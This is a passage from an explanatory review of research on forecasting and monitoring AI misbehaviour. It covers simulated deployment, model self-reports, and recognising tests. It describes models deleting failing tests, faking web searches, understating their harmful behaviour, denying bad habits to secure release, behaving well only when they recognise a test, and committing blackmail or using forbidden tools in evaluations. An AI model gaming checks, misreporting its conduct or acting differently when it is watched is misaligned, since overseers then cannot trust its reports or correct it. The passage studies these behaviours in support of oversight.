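A further difficulty is that an overall rate of 1 in 2,000 can arise in different ways. Every prompt might have a 0.05% chance of leading to a deleted test, or one prompt in 2,000 might lead to it every time. Running an ordinary prompt thousands of times would reveal the first pattern and never the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this by estimating the probability of a bad output for each of several hundred prompts. If prompt i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad output when each prompt runs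 once is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

so the few most dangerous prompts often account for most of the risk. The researchers fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small set of prompts and use it to predict how high the worst would be in a much larger set. When they forecast the risk for 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000, but not to tell 50 cases a day from 200.

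### Forecasting behaviour in use

The most direct way to estimate how often a model will misbehave in use is to give it real users' prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took anonymised conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast and compared it with the rate after release.

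Across three releases, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, assuming each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall. The simulation helped mainly with behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

Its largest error concerned a behaviour about as rare as the deleted tests. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or about 1 in 2,800. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and much less to changes in what users asked. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.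 A frequency that is accurate for the right prompts in simulation can therefore still be wrong for the product people use.

The simulation can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a million simulated ones.

### What models report about their own behaviour

Measuring these rates is expensive, so a developer might hope to ask the model for them instead. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested how well this works on nine evaluations. Five covered demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, giving in to a user who disagrees, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, and lying under pressure. The other four placed the model in longer tasks, where it could use a forbidden tool, break an airline's booking policy, hand a customer over to a human, or do serious harm such as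 blackmail.

The twelve model entries were six small and medium-sized models, plus three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each tested with reasoning on and off. Every evaluation had several conditions, such as different exam subjects. The researchers measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each condition, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour.

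| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, after seeing the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
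| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The predictions fitted the model's own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than they did other models' behaviour (0.25). Larger models' self-reports were not detectably better than smaller models', though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model asked about itself mostly describes AI assistants in general.

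Other models' behaviour was the best predictor partly because models behave alike on some of the evaluations. On exam accuracy, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model, so self-knowledge could add little. On breaking the airline's policy, nearly all of the reliable variation was model-specific, so this is where an overseer would have needed self-reports most. But the models' predictions about themselves were no help there, even after they had seen the task (0.11), and neither was other models' behaviour (−0.09). These figures are rough, since that evaluation had only seven conditions and the models saw only the start of each task.

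The models also understated harmful behaviour. When they answered from a description, they estimated their own rates 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low for using forbidden tools. Their estimates for themselves were 15 points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, but 7 points higher on exam accuracy, where a high rate looks good. An overseer can therefore get a less biased answer by asking what a capable AI assistant would do.

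The results on handing customers to a human bear directly on whether a model will defer. In that evaluation, a simulated customer keeps demanding something the airline forbids. The models underestimated by 38 points how often they would pass the customer to a human, compared with 11 points when the question was about AI agents in general. An airline that planned its staffing from the self-reports would have far too few people on duty.

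The study could not test reports of rare behaviour. With reasoning on or off, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 committed none of the serious harms in 480 runs, which left no variation to predict. Their true average rates in those scenarios could still be as high as 0.6%.

Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models to predict how often they would answer "Yes" to various kinds of question. The training improved their predictions but also changed their answers. The tracked measure of behaviour moved by an average of 27 points for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 5 for Gemma-4-31B. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described the model as it was before training. An overseer who trains a model to report on itself therefore has to measure its behaviour again afterwards.

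The improvement did not extend to other kinds of self-report either. In a separate experiment, training raised Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next reply, such as the second word, from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on the evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An overseer who counts misbehaviour in tests assumes that the model behaves the same way in use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The simulated conversations resembled real ones much more closely than the traditional tests did.

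Suppose the coding assistant recognises tests at about these rates and deletes failing tests in 1 of 2,000 runs it takes to be real, but never in runs it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it deletes failing tests in 1 of 200,000 test runs. In use, it does so in about 1 of 2,100 runs, or 47 times a day. More test runs would make the estimate of the testing rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

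Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies with mixed results. When behaviour does change, it can get better or worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave worse in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences. An overseer also can't rely on the model to mention its suspicion. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, warns that a model's silence about being tested is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

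### Models with a reason to misreport

If a company releases a model only when the model reports a low rate of misbehaviour, a model that aims to be released has a reason to report 0% whatever it expects to do. How strongly a report of 0% supports the conclusion that the model will behave well then depends on how often a misbehaving model would admit to misbehaving.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the coding assistant has the habit of deleting tests. Assistants with the habit admit it 20% of the time when asked, and assistants without it wrongly say that they have it 1% of the time. An admission raises the probability of the habit to

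(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 69%.

A denial lowers the probability that the assistant has the habit only from 10% to 8%, about as much as 500 clean runs would. If assistants with the habit hide it and say they have it only 1% of the time, the same rate as assistants without it, neither answer changes the 10%. Six thousand clean runs would still lower it to about 0.6%, provided the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use.

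A false denial may also come from ignorance, or from training that taught the model to deny bad behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried to separate these explanations with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would show, then repeated the question with the sensitive behaviour removed. The difference between the two answers gives the rate of that behaviour without the model having to admit to it. This method might have revealed rates that the models knew and concealed, but its results did not correlate with their behaviour.

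Other results suggest that denial does play a part. When the researchers stated in the question that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%. Slang and a reassurance that other models did the same thing made Llama 4 Maverick's reports on forbidden tools more informative, but didn't improve the other models' reports. The researchers accept that they can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

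A false report is easier to catch on some readings than on others. The assistant can't change where the engraver was born, so grading will expose a false credence about correctness wherever someone knows the answer. A model does control its own behaviour, so if it recognises tests, it can report a 0% chance of misbehaving, behave well in every test and appear perfectly accurate. Checks on its behaviour after release are much harder to defeat, but some of the harm may have occurred by then.

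### When a report adds to sampling

An overseer who can easily run the real situation several times will get a better estimate by counting the model's answers than by asking the model for a probability. The self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar collected from descriptions were off by an average of 25 percentage points. An estimate from three runs has an average error of at most 25 points, whatever the true rate, so by this rough measure the self-reports were no more accurate than estimates from about three runs.

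The comparison is less one-sided when the real situation is hard to reproduce. Blandfort and Pawar also used another model to generate scenarios from a description, then counted what the tested models did in them. These counts had an average correlation of 0.14 with the behaviour of interest, compared with 0.24 for self-predictions based on the exact test questions. For blackmail and other serious harms, though, the generated scenarios did much better (0.56 compared with 0.18). Self-predictions based on the exact questions also added a little information beyond other models' behaviour, with a partial correlation of 0.12. For self-reports from a description, the partial correlation was 0.04, and the true value could easily be zero.

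A report can also answer questions that repeated sampling can't, such as whether an answer is right (a model can make the same mistake every time) or what happened in a particular run. If the coding assistant says it has run a program, repeating the task shows how often it makes that claim falsely, but not whether it did so this time. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained a model to answer such questions by adding a second role, called the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and activations, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant. In one part of the training, the observer stated the probability of a behaviour, and the Brier score compared this with the rate in the assistant's sampled replies. Further training kept the assistant close to its original behaviour, so that what the observer was learning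 to predict would not change.

On five tests, such as detecting lies under pressure, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907. Asking the assistant directly gave 0.776, and an outside model reading the transcript scored 0.828. Two larger models that had the same training data but not the assistant's weights scored below 0.7, which suggests that the observer used information from inside the network. However, these scores came from the token probabilities of the observer's answer choices. When the observer reasoned and then stated a percentage, it scored 0.823, about the same as a strong outside model.

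Such an observer could help find rare behaviour in use, but false alarms would outnumber real cases. Suppose 50 of a day's 100,000 runs include a deleted test, and the observer catches all 50 but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It would flag about 1,050 runs, and about 1 in 21 of those would be a real case. People would still have to check the flagged runs, but without the observer they would find only 1 real case in every 2,000 runs they read.
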